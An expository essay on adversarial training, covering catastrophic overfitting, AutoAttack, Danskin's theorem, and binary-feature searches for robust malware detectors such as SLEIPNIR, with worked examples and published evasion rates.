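In this failure, called "catastrophic overfitting", accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images. A designer who monitors only one-step attacks can miss the collapse. For example, the FGSM-trained network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Stopping training before the collapse kept accuracy under attack at 38.86%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%, compared with 85.32% for the network trained from random starts.

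Wong and colleagues suspected that one-step training from the original image fails because the network is trained only on features that have moved by exactly ε or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of a random start to smaller changes, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. If a feature starts at a uniformly random point and then moves by a step of ε, its average distance from the original value is ¾ε. A step of 2ε moves it to the edge of the box from any start, so the advantage disappears. This fits the collapse at a step size of 16.

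A random start does not permanently solve the problem. At ε = 16, the same 2020 paper found 22.24% accuracy under attack for random-start FGSM training and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 0.00% accuracy for a one-step method at the largest perturbation tested, against 4.13% for ten-step training. One-step training can therefore be useful at a small ε, but only if a much stronger search tests the result.

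### AutoAttack

PGD can be too weak for testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identified its fixed step size and the usual logarithmic loss as two causes of failure. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found.

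They also designed a loss that does not flatten when scores are large. It divides the gap between the true class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged.

Across 43 networks trained for robustness, attacks using the logarithmic loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the best fixed-step PGD and 54.00% with Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 48.53%, so changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. Some of these networks masked their gradients, so the comparison doesn't refute the conjecture about PGD for the networks Mądry and colleagues trained. But it does show that a network that withstands PGD on the logarithmic loss may still fail against other first-order attacks.

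AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. It needs changes before it can be used on malware detectors, because its new loss needs at least three classes and a detector has only two.

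RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks entries by accuracy under the AutoAttack suite. A designer could tune a defence to AutoAttack, so the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites attacks tailored to individual defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

### How robust image classifiers have become

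Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably from the 45.8% of 2017. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8, with 93.68% on unaltered images. The previous best was about 71%. They still trained with ten-step PGD, but on 500 million images, about seven eighths of them synthetic. When *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on RobustBench's list for this setting, the list held 98 robust models, all published between 2018 and 2024, so it had no later result to compare with the 73.71%.

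More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on datasets that varied in size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates about eight orders of magnitude beyond all the computation in their experiments.

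Part of the gap comes from altered test images that no longer clearly match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong, and the team judged from their answers that 727 did not clearly show the object named by the label. Some showed no clear object, and others seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The min-max formula assumes that y stays correct throughout S(x), and at ε = 8 this is false for some images. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. The team estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image that the network did. These figures are rough because the only human judges were three members of the team.

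Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the limit in the networks by studying the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so a small change is usually enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs. A calculation for idealised ellipsoids supports this correlation, but it does not establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. Invalid images could explain most of the gap between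 90% and 100%, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a failure of the networks.

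## Does training on the worst cases found reduce the true worst-case loss?

After each inner search, adversarial training moves θ against the average gradient of the loss at the altered files, treating those files as fixed. But once θ changes, a different member of S(x) may have the highest loss, so it isn't obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss.

### The gradient of a maximum

For a single file, write the worst-case loss as φ(θ) = max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y). The mathematician John Danskin showed in the 1960s how to differentiate such a maximum. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, lists the conditions. S(x) must be compact, which for vectors of numbers means closed and bounded. The loss must be continuous, and differentiable in θ for every x′. Its gradient with respect to θ must also vary continuously with θ and x′. The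 slope of φ in a direction d is then

max over x\* of d·∇θL(θ, x\*, y)

where x\* ranges over every member of S(x) that has the highest loss at the current θ.

If only one member has the highest loss, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that member. The worst case moves as θ changes, but the designer can ignore this because it has no effect to first order. A small enough step against the gradient lowers φ, unless the gradient is zero.

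We can check this with the earlier linear detector, which has weights (2, −1). At ε = 0.6, the worst version of the input (1, 0.5) is (0.4, 1.1), where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about (−0.23, −0.63). Differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss gives the same gradient. At the unaltered input, the gradient is about (−0.18, −0.09). Training on the worst case therefore mainly moves the second weight from −1 towards zero, its value in the more robust detector.

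Binary features fit the theorem well. S(x) is then a finite set of vectors, so it is compact, and the loss is automatically continuous in x′ because the vectors are isolated points. The theorem doesn't require S(x) to be connected or convex. The worst-case loss is the largest of a finite list of functions of θ, so the only remaining condition is that each function be smooth.

Networks with ReLUs, units that output their input sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, do not quite meet that condition. A unit's slope jumps where its sum crosses zero, so the loss has kinks at some values of θ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs an exact maximiser. The paper warns that a point with a loss below the maximum can give a gradient of zero. Suppose one altered file has a loss of 0.2 that stays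 constant under small changes to θ, while another has a loss of 1 that training could reduce. If the search returns the first file, θ doesn't move and the worst case stays at 1.

There is rarely proof that PGD has found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still helps, because it applies to a smaller set in which the point found is the true maximum. The training step therefore lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the loss elsewhere in S(x) may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search. It instead justifies adversarial training by its practical results, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

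### When two worst cases tie

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss as long as that gradient isn't zero. This is false when several maximisers tie.

Suppose a detector has two parameters, θ, and two altered versions of a file both have a loss of 1. Both losses are linear in θ, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A descent step of 0.1 times the first gradient changes θ by (−0.1, −0.2). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, which is now the worst-case loss. A smaller step would reduce the rise but not prevent it. Changing θ by (−0.1, 0) instead lowers both losses to 0.9.

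Danskin's formula gives the same answer. Along (−1, −2), the two losses have slopes of −5 and 3, so the worst-case loss has the larger slope, 3. Along (−1, 0), both slopes are −1.

Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample to the claim and proposed a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input and combines their gradients with non-negative weights that sum to 1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi chooses these weights to approximate the direction of steepest descent from a finite number of examples, although the theorem involves every maximiser. In the example above, equal weights give a combined gradient of (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

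Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each unit's values using the rest of the batch), DDi trained more stably than PGD and gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a more common design. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this result. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in his lecture that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

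One possible reason, suggested by the two-parameter example, is that a bad step does little harm if the next search finds the altered file whose loss it raised. After the bad step in that example, the second altered file is the only maximiser, and a step of 0.1 times its gradient changes θ by (−0.1, +0.2). Together the two steps move θ by (−0.2, 0) and lower both losses to 0.8, just as two steps along (−1, 0) would have done.

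Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same problem when the step is large enough. If the second loss had started at 0.9, the same step would have raised it to 1.2, which is still above the original worst case. Training tends to produce near ties, because lowering the highest loss brings it closer to the next highest. Mądry and colleagues' repeated searches ended at many different points with similar losses, which suggests that near ties are common for images.

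### A falling loss can mean a weaker search

The highest loss that a search finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Suppose a search finds a loss of 0.9 early in training, when the true maximum is 1.0, and a loss of 0.4 later, when the true maximum is 1.2. The recorded training loss has more than halved, but the detector has become less robust.

Training can cause the search to miss points with high loss, because each step lowers the loss only at the points that the search found. The result may be gradient masking instead of robustness.

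Catastrophic overfitting clearly shows that training on the worst cases found can fail to reduce the true worst-case loss. Robey and colleagues compared the best saved version of an FGSM-trained network with the final one. Accuracy on FGSM images barely changed, from 94.26% to 94.22%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 42.64% to 1.49%.

A stronger search can expose such a collapse, but it cannot prove that the detector is safe. Proving safety requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is the subject of certified robustness.

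### When the two sides take turns

Training may fail to converge even when the search finds the exact worst case. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* gives an example with a linear classifier, trained with hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), plus a penalty on large weights. Each feature has a mean of μ in one class and −μ in the other. A feature is non-robust if the attacker can shift it by at least |μ|, which is enough to move its mean to zero or past it.

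Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.3 for malware and −0.3 for benign files, and the attacker can shift it by 0.7 in both classes. If the detector gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the malware mean to −0.4 and the benign mean to 0.4. The detector then retrains on the altered data and gives the feature a negative weight. Now the attacker does best by pushing in the opposite direction, which moves the malware mean to 1.0, and retraining makes the weight positive again. The weight changes sign every round, although a weight of zero would remove any benefit from attacking the feature.

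The paper proves that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. Training reaches the robust classifier when the designer instead substitutes the exact formula for the worst case into the loss and minimises that loss directly.

In this game, however, each side replies fully to the other's last move, whereas practical adversarial training changes θ only slightly before it searches again. The smaller steps matter for a linear detector because its worst-case loss is convex in the weights. Ilyas and colleagues use a form of Danskin's theorem for convex losses. It states that the gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, which is the slope of a plane that touches that loss from below. A step against a subgradient can raise the worst-case loss, as in the tie example, but training still converges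 to the minimum if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. In the example with the 0.7 shift, small steps would bring the weight towards zero from either side.

In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) prove convergence for a method that updates the parameters and the perturbations together in small steps. Their proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, and they state that deep networks do not meet these conditions. Even a linear detector with logistic loss does not meet the second condition, because its loss is convex in the input. Binary features also violate it, because concavity is defined using the points between two inputs, and the points between two binary vectors are not binary.

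*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that the existing equilibrium analyses cover only toy models, such as linear ones, and players that do not change during training. But it attributes robust overfitting in deep networks to a similar fault, in which the network memorises non-robust features after the designer reduces the step size late in training. The linear result is therefore better evidence of how training can go wrong than of how often it does.

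### Whether attacker and defender should share a loss

Robey and colleagues also changed how they search for worst cases, because they objected to using the same loss for the attacker and the defender. The logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the classification error once suitably scaled. Lowering this bound helps the defender, but an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

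Their attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one:

M = (score of the wrong class) − (score of the true class)

Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), searches once for each wrong class and keeps the altered input with the largest M. If the true maximum of M is positive, that input is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, S(x) contains none. The defender then lowers the ordinary logarithmic loss at the chosen input.

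The change to an input that raises the loss most may not cause an error, even when another allowed change would. Suppose a linear classifier with three classes gives the input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. At the point (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0. If the attacker can move the point by a distance of up to 0.8, the logarithmic loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where it reaches 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. BETA moves the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the loss is only 0.92, but the classifier is wrong because the third class scores 0.57 and the first scores 0.43.

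BETA was nearly as strong an attack as AutoAttack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster on average.

BETA mainly made training more stable. A network trained with ten-step PGD reached 46.74% accuracy under PGD at its best but ended training at 39.90%, while one trained with BETA peaked at 45.67% and ended at 45.39%. A designer who saves the best version of the network therefore gains no robustness against PGD by using BETA, though accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher with BETA, at 85.37% compared with 83.71%. Training with BETA also takes more computation, because the search runs separately for every wrong class.

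For a malware detector, the change makes almost no difference. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, and the logarithmic loss is

L = ln(1 + eᴹ)

L rises whenever M rises, so the same altered file maximises both. Their gradients with respect to the input also point in the same direction, because the gradient of L is the gradient of M multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it takes the same steps for either objective unless the detector is so confident that this factor rounds to zero, which stops the search. Maximising M avoids this form of gradient masking, so it may still be the better choice for an attack.

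The two-class case could also help settle what causes robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute it to giving the attacker the wrong objective. If they are right, a two-class detector should not suffer from it, because the wrong and right objectives coincide when there are only two classes. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* offers an explanation that should not depend on the number of classes.

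### Repeated retraining on three malware families

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of separate objectives to Windows malware. It describes the task as bilevel optimisation, in which an outer problem chooses the detector and an inner problem finds the attacker's best response. Each side can have its own loss, and the attacker's loss is highest when the detector labels malware benign.

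Researchers compared three ways of training a detector. The first used only unaltered files. The second used an automated attack tool, MAB-malware, to alter malicious training files to evade the first detector, then retrained the detector once with the successful versions added. The third repeated this cycle, attacking each new detector and adding the successful versions to all the earlier ones, until the tool found no more. MAB-malware works on actual programs and learns by trial which alterations tend to succeed.

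The experiment treated three malware families separately, with 250 malicious and 250 benign samples for each. The evasion rates on held-out malware were:

| Family | Unaltered files only | One round of retraining | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0.00% |

Repeated retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered files. For Strab, accuracy rose from 90% to 98%.

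One round of retraining was not enough for Strab or DCRat, which fits the weak results Grosse and colleagues got from a single round in 2016. Against DCRat, the attack tool produced a full batch of 155 successful files in each of three rounds, then suddenly stopped succeeding. Against Strab, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new successes in successive rounds. The jump from 25 to 99 shows that a detector can become easier to attack after retraining on the worst cases found so far. Keeping the files from every earlier round probably helped, because a detector that must still handle old attacks cannot swing back and forth as in the linear game.

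The experiment doesn't show that separate losses caused the improvement, because Jurečková and colleagues did not compare their method with repeated retraining under a shared loss. With two classes, the choice between separate and shared losses should matter little. Their detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so its training takes no gradient steps and Danskin's theorem does not apply. They leave neural networks for future work.

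The test sets were also small. Judging by the percentages, each family had about 50 malicious files, so 1.89% is one file out of 53. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack on Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure apparently comes from that one file. Even when none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The text and tables also disagree in places. In the text, DCRat's evasion rate rises slightly to 90% after one round, but in the tables it falls from 96%.

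Jurečková and colleagues chose these families because the same tool had often succeeded against them in earlier work, so high initial evasion rates were likely. They describe the final state as an approximate Nash equilibrium and as the maximum robustness achievable with their features and type of detector. An equilibrium requires that no other permitted attack do better, but they used MAB-malware for both training and testing. The evasion rates are therefore lower bounds, and a different search might still find altered files that the final detectors miss.

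## How is the worst case found when each feature is either present or absent?

PGD moves each feature a little at a time, but a file either contains an API call or doesn't. Al-Dujaili and colleagues devised four inner searches for such binary features and built them into SLEIPNIR, a training framework that works on a saddle-point problem.

### What the attacker may change

In SLEIPNIR, the attacker can add features to a malicious file but can never remove any. For a file x with m possible features, the perturbation set is

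S(x) = all binary vectors x̄ of length m with x̄ⱼ = 1 wherever xⱼ = 1

With three possible features, malware at (1,0,0) has four permitted versions: itself, (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). Malware at (0,1,1) has two, itself and (1,1,1). Each absent feature doubles the count, so S(x) contains 2ᵏ versions, where k is the number of absent features. A program that contains 100 of the 22,761 API calls has 2²²⁶⁶¹ permitted versions, a number with 6,822 digits.

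*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason for the rule. Without a program's source code, nobody can tell from the feature vector whether removing an API call would break the program, whereas adding a call should leave its behaviour unchanged. The paper reports on a 2019 competition that used the same features, and two of its authors had also worked on SLEIPNIR.

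The ban on removals is thus a precaution that real attackers may not have to follow. A malware author with the source code may be able to replace or remove a call. The resulting vector is outside S(x), so a low worst-case loss over S(x) does not guarantee a low loss on it. S(x) may also include vectors that no working program could have.

The rule also sets no limit on the number of additions, whereas Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20. The vector with every feature present therefore belongs to S(x) for every malicious file, and a fully robust detector has to label it malicious. A harder problem arises when an ordinary benign program contains all the API calls of some malicious program and a few more, because its vector is then a permitted version of the malware. The detector can give that vector only one label, so it must either flag the benign program or leave the malware a way to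 evade detection. A better search cannot resolve this, because the conflict comes from the features and the definition of S(x).

### Why the search still needs gradients

With a handful of features, a designer could compute the loss for every member of S(x) and take the highest. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ruled this out for real files because the number of versions grows exponentially. A faster method is to try adding each missing feature on its own, keep the best addition and repeat. Verwer and colleagues considered this too slow as well, since each round could need up to 22,761 trials and a search sometimes takes hundreds of additions to reach a local peak.

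One gradient computation estimates the effect of each possible feature addition. The gradient exists because the detector's formula accepts fractional inputs, even though a real program either contains an API call or doesn't. But the estimate can be far off, as it was for the three-feature toy detector, because the gradient describes small changes and adding a feature moves its input from 0 to 1.

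Two of the four methods, dFGSM and rFGSM, use this estimate to search through fractional values and then round the result, while BGA and BCA use it to move directly from one binary vector to another. Al-Dujaili and colleagues started every search at the original file, although their definitions allow a start anywhere in S(x). All four methods return the original if they find nothing with a higher loss.

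A detector with four features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its malicious score is

s = 0.8 + 1.2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.4x₃ − 0.9x₄

It labels a file malicious when s is positive, and its loss on malware is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). A malicious file at (1,0,0,0) has a score of 2.0. Its eight permitted versions are:

| Version | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 1.6 | 0.18 |
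| (1,0,0,1) | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| (1,0,1,1) | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| (1,1,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| (1,1,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| (1,1,0,1) | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| (1,1,1,1) | −0.8 | 1.17 |

The true maximum of the loss is at (1,1,1,1), which the detector labels benign. The gradient of the loss is always a positive multiple of (−1.2, 1.5, 0.4, 0.9), the weights with their signs reversed.

### Searching between 0 and 1, then rounding

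dFGSM, or multi-step FGSM with deterministic rounding, takes the same steps as PGD but clips each feature to the range from 0 to 1. After k steps, when feature j has reached the value xⱼᵏ, the method sets every feature above a threshold α to 1 and the rest to 0. It then restores any feature of the original file that has disappeared:

x̄ⱼ = 1 if xⱼᵏ > α or xⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise

It returns x̄ or the original x, whichever has the higher loss. The idea comes from integer programming, where people often solve an easier problem with fractional values and then round the solution.

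In the four-feature case, 30 steps of 0.02 move every feature by 0.6. The first feature falls from 1 to 0.4 and the others rise from 0 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, rounding gives (0,1,1,1), and restoring the first feature gives (1,1,1,1), the true maximum. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would return the original file unchanged. The steps use only the sign of the gradient, so the third feature moves as far as the second even though its weight is much smaller.

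rFGSM takes the same steps but draws a separate threshold for each feature, uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature at 0.6 then becomes 1 with probability 0.6. The three additions are independent, so the method finds (1,1,1,1) with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 per draw. It finds a version that evades the detector with probability 0.36, because the second and fourth features are enough for that. Ten draws would include the true maximum at least once with probability 91%.

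dFGSM looks better on this example, but it always returns the same version against the same detector. rFGSM can return any of the eight, and during training it makes a new draw each time a file comes up. It can therefore expose the detector to more of S(x).

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, which allow a total movement of 1. They wanted steps small enough to follow the gradient and a path long enough that rounding would not cancel the movement. A feature whose gradient stays positive moves from 0 to 1, where practically any threshold below 1 will set it. On the four-feature detector, both methods would then find the maximum essentially every time. The random thresholds matter only for features that stop at a fractional value because their gradient vanishes or changes sign.

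This can happen when features interact. Suppose a file lacks two features, a and b, and the detector's score is 2 − 2.5a − 2.5b + 6ab. Adding either feature lowers the score from 2 to −0.5, which evades detection, but adding both raises it to 3. With steps of 0.02, both features rise together until the gradient changes sign at about 0.42, then oscillate around that point. After 50 steps both are at 0.4, and the loss has risen from 0.13 to 0.32. dFGSM with a threshold of 0.5 rounds both features back to 0 and returns the original file. rFGSM sets exactly one of them to 1 with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it finds a worst case on nearly half of its draws.

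Random thresholds don't always stop rounding from undoing the search's progress. In *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) tracked the loss on a malicious file during an rFGSM search against a network trained with the same method. The loss rose, but the changes did not pass the rounding threshold, so the final rounding step cancelled them. A low final loss may therefore result from rounding, even when S(x) contains versions of the file with a much higher loss.

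Verwer and colleagues consider this the main problem with the approach, since the loss at a fractional point may be a poor predictor of the loss after rounding. The method also enforces the ban on removals only at the end. In the four-feature example, the first feature fell to 0.4 before the method restored it. This does not affect a linear detector, because its gradient has the same direction everywhere. With a neural network, the search would compute later gradients for a file that had partly lost an original feature. Those gradients may favour additions that no longer help once the feature is restored.

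### Moving from one binary vector to another

Bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA) avoid rounding because they visit only members of S(x). Both estimate how much the loss would rise if a feature switched between 0 and 1:

gⱼ = (1 − 2xⱼ)·∂L/∂xⱼ

The factor 1 − 2xⱼ is 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one, because switching off a present feature lowers its value.

At each step, BGA switches every feature that meets the condition

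gⱼ ≥ ‖∇L‖/√m

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all m entries had the same size, each would be exactly ‖∇L‖/√m. The rule therefore selects features that contribute at least an equal share to the length of the gradient, in the direction that raises the loss. BGA then restores any original features it has switched off and computes a new gradient. After k steps, it returns the vector with the highest loss among all those it visited.

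BCA differs only in switching one feature per step, the one with the largest gⱼ. Grosse and colleagues had successfully used a similar search against Android detectors. With 50 steps, BCA can add at most 50 features, while BGA can add many more in a single step. Verwer and colleagues note that adding one feature at a time makes slow progress when there are thousands of features.

On the four-feature detector, both methods stop short of the maximum. All entries of the gradient share a factor that does not affect the choice, so we leave it out. At (1,0,0,0), the values of gⱼ are then 1.2, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The length of the gradient is about 2.16, and dividing by √4 gives BGA a threshold of 1.08, which the first and second features exceed. BGA switches off the first and switches on the second, then restores the first, which gives (1,1,0,0) with a score of 0.5.

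At this new vector, the values are 1.2, −1.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Only the first feature passes the threshold. BGA switches it off and immediately restores it, so the vector stays the same in this step and every remaining one.

BCA adds the second feature because it has the largest value, 1.5. It next selects the first feature, at 1.2, but restoring that feature undoes the step, so BCA also stays at (1,1,0,0).

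The loss there is 0.47, while the true maximum is 1.17. The detector is wrong on two of the eight versions, but a designer who took 0.47 for the maximum would conclude that it is right on all of them, because an error requires a loss of at least 0.69.

The stall occurs because the rules rank a removal that the attacker is not allowed to make. The first feature is strong evidence that the file is malicious, so removing it would help the attacker a lot. If the rules ignored features that are already present, BCA would add the second, fourth and third features in turn and reach the maximum in three steps. BGA would reach it in two if it also left the features already present out of the gradient's length.

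The same stall can occur with a neural network. BCA stalls whenever an original feature has the largest gⱼ, because undoing the step returns it to the same vector and gradient, and it then makes the same choice again. BGA is less likely to stall because it can add other features in the same step, but it does stall when no absent feature passes its threshold and no added feature qualifies for removal.

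Starting elsewhere in S(x) helps somewhat. Suppose each absent feature of the four-feature file starts at 1 with probability ½. Both methods then add the second feature if it is missing, but leave the third and fourth unchanged. They therefore reach the maximum with probability ¼, when the third and fourth features both start at 1. Random starts may be less useful on real files, where this procedure would add more than 11,000 API calls at once to a typical program. Verwer and colleagues got poor results from purely random starts with their own search, and instead drew starting points according to how often each feature appears in benign files.

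### Whether the published code also stalls

ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), the code repository for the SLEIPNIR paper, implements BGA and BCA in the functions bga_k and bca_k. Both functions compute gⱼ as printed, include the original features in the ranking and restore them afterwards. Tracing the four-feature case through each function by hand again ends at (1,1,0,0), so the published code has the same stall as the printed rules. The trace does not show how often BGA or BCA stalled on real malware.

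The same file contains grosse_k, a search based on the method of Grosse and colleagues, which does exclude features that are already present. In a hand calculation, it reaches (1,1,1,1) after three additions. It follows the gradient of the log-probability of the benign label instead of the gradient of the loss. With two labels, these gradients point in the same direction, so the exclusion explains the different result on this example.

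In the 2018 experiment, grosse_k evaded the ordinarily trained network much more often than BCA did. The stall could explain this difference, since the two searches otherwise work nearly the same way. Confirming this would require rerunning BCA with the original features excluded.

Verwer and colleagues also leave the original features unchanged in their search, greedy random accelerated multi-bit search (GRAMS). It first switches the eight remaining features with the largest gradients. If the loss rises, GRAMS keeps the change and doubles the number of features to switch in the next step. Otherwise it halves the number, and it stops when switching even one feature fails to raise the loss. One variant adds random jumps to escape local peaks, and another repeats the search from ten starting points based on benign files.

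Against a detector trained with rFGSM, the plain version of GRAMS evaded detection with 42.4% of the malware, compared with only 8.0% for rFGSM. So rFGSM also missed many of the harmful versions in S(x), although it does not stall as BGA and BCA do. GRAMS is a local search too and may stop below the true maximum.

### The training loop

SLEIPNIR can use any of these searches for the inner maximisation. Starting from random parameters, it repeats the following steps until training converges:

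1. Take a small batch of malicious and benign files.
2. For each malicious file x, search S(x) for a version with a high loss on the current network.
3. Replace the malicious files with the versions found, and leave the benign files as they are.
4. Adjust the network's parameters once to lower the average loss on this new batch.

Each round therefore works on the min-max problem for one batch, with S(x) containing only x for benign files. Each batch held 16 files, half of them malicious in the published code. With 50 search steps, each malicious file needs 50 gradients for the search and one for the parameter update, while each benign file needs only the update gradient. This training therefore takes about 26 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

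The altered versions replace the malicious originals, so the network trains on an original only when the search finds nothing worse. The quality of the search therefore matters. If the search stalls at (1,1,0,0) in the four-feature case, the training step changes the constant and the weights of the first two features, but not the weights of the third and fourth, because those features are 0 in that vector. They still count as evidence that a file is benign. Training on (1,1,1,1) would raise all four weights and so reduce the attacker's gain from adding the third and fourth features.

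A weak search can also affect which version of the network the designer keeps. Al-Dujaili and colleagues saved the parameters with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. In ALFA-group's code, the malware part of this loss is the larger of the loss on unaltered malware and the loss under attack. The script for reproducing the paper's experiments uses the same search for this attack as for training. A network that had learned to resist only that search would therefore also do well in validation.

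SLEIPNIR leaves benign files unaltered because their authors have no reason to make them look like malware. ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* (2019), the code and instructions for the competition, excludes adversarial versions of benign programs for the same reason. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a malware author might create misleading benign programs and get them into a detector's training data, an attack known as poisoning. They leave that possibility for future work.

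## How far did this training close the blind spots in the 2018 malware experiment?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used SLEIPNIR to train four Windows malware detectors, one with each inner search. They trained a fifth on unaltered files only and a sixth on adversarial examples from the search of Grosse and colleagues. They tested all six on unaltered malware and on malware altered by each of the five searches.

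The files came from a collection of 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign programs. The researchers labeled them with VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on each file. A file counted as malicious if more than half of the scanners flagged it and as benign if none did, so the data contain few borderline cases. The experiment used 19,000 files of each kind, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

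Every detector used the same 22,761 API-call features and had three hidden layers of 300 units. Training lasted 150 epochs, or passes through the training files. Each search took 50 steps in both training and testing.

### Evasion rates

The rates below are shares of all 3,800 malicious test files, including those that the detector missed before any alteration.

| Training method | Unaltered malware | Search used in training | Most successful search |
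|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | – | 99.7% (all except BCA) |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 99.2% (Grosse) |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 5.9% | 35.0% (Grosse) |
| BGA | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.4% (Grosse) |
| BCA | 7.6% | 7.9% | 99.5% (dFGSM and rFGSM) |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 15.6% | 69.3% (dFGSM and rFGSM) |

Four of the five searches succeeded against the ordinary detector with all but about 11 of the 3,800 files. BCA succeeded with only 41.7% of the files, possibly because of the stall described earlier.

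Each adversarially trained detector withstood the search it had trained on, with alterations raising its evasion rate by at most 1.6 percentage points over the rate for unaltered malware. But a different search evaded the dFGSM and BCA detectors almost every time, so a designer who tested each detector only with its training search would wrongly conclude that all five methods had worked.

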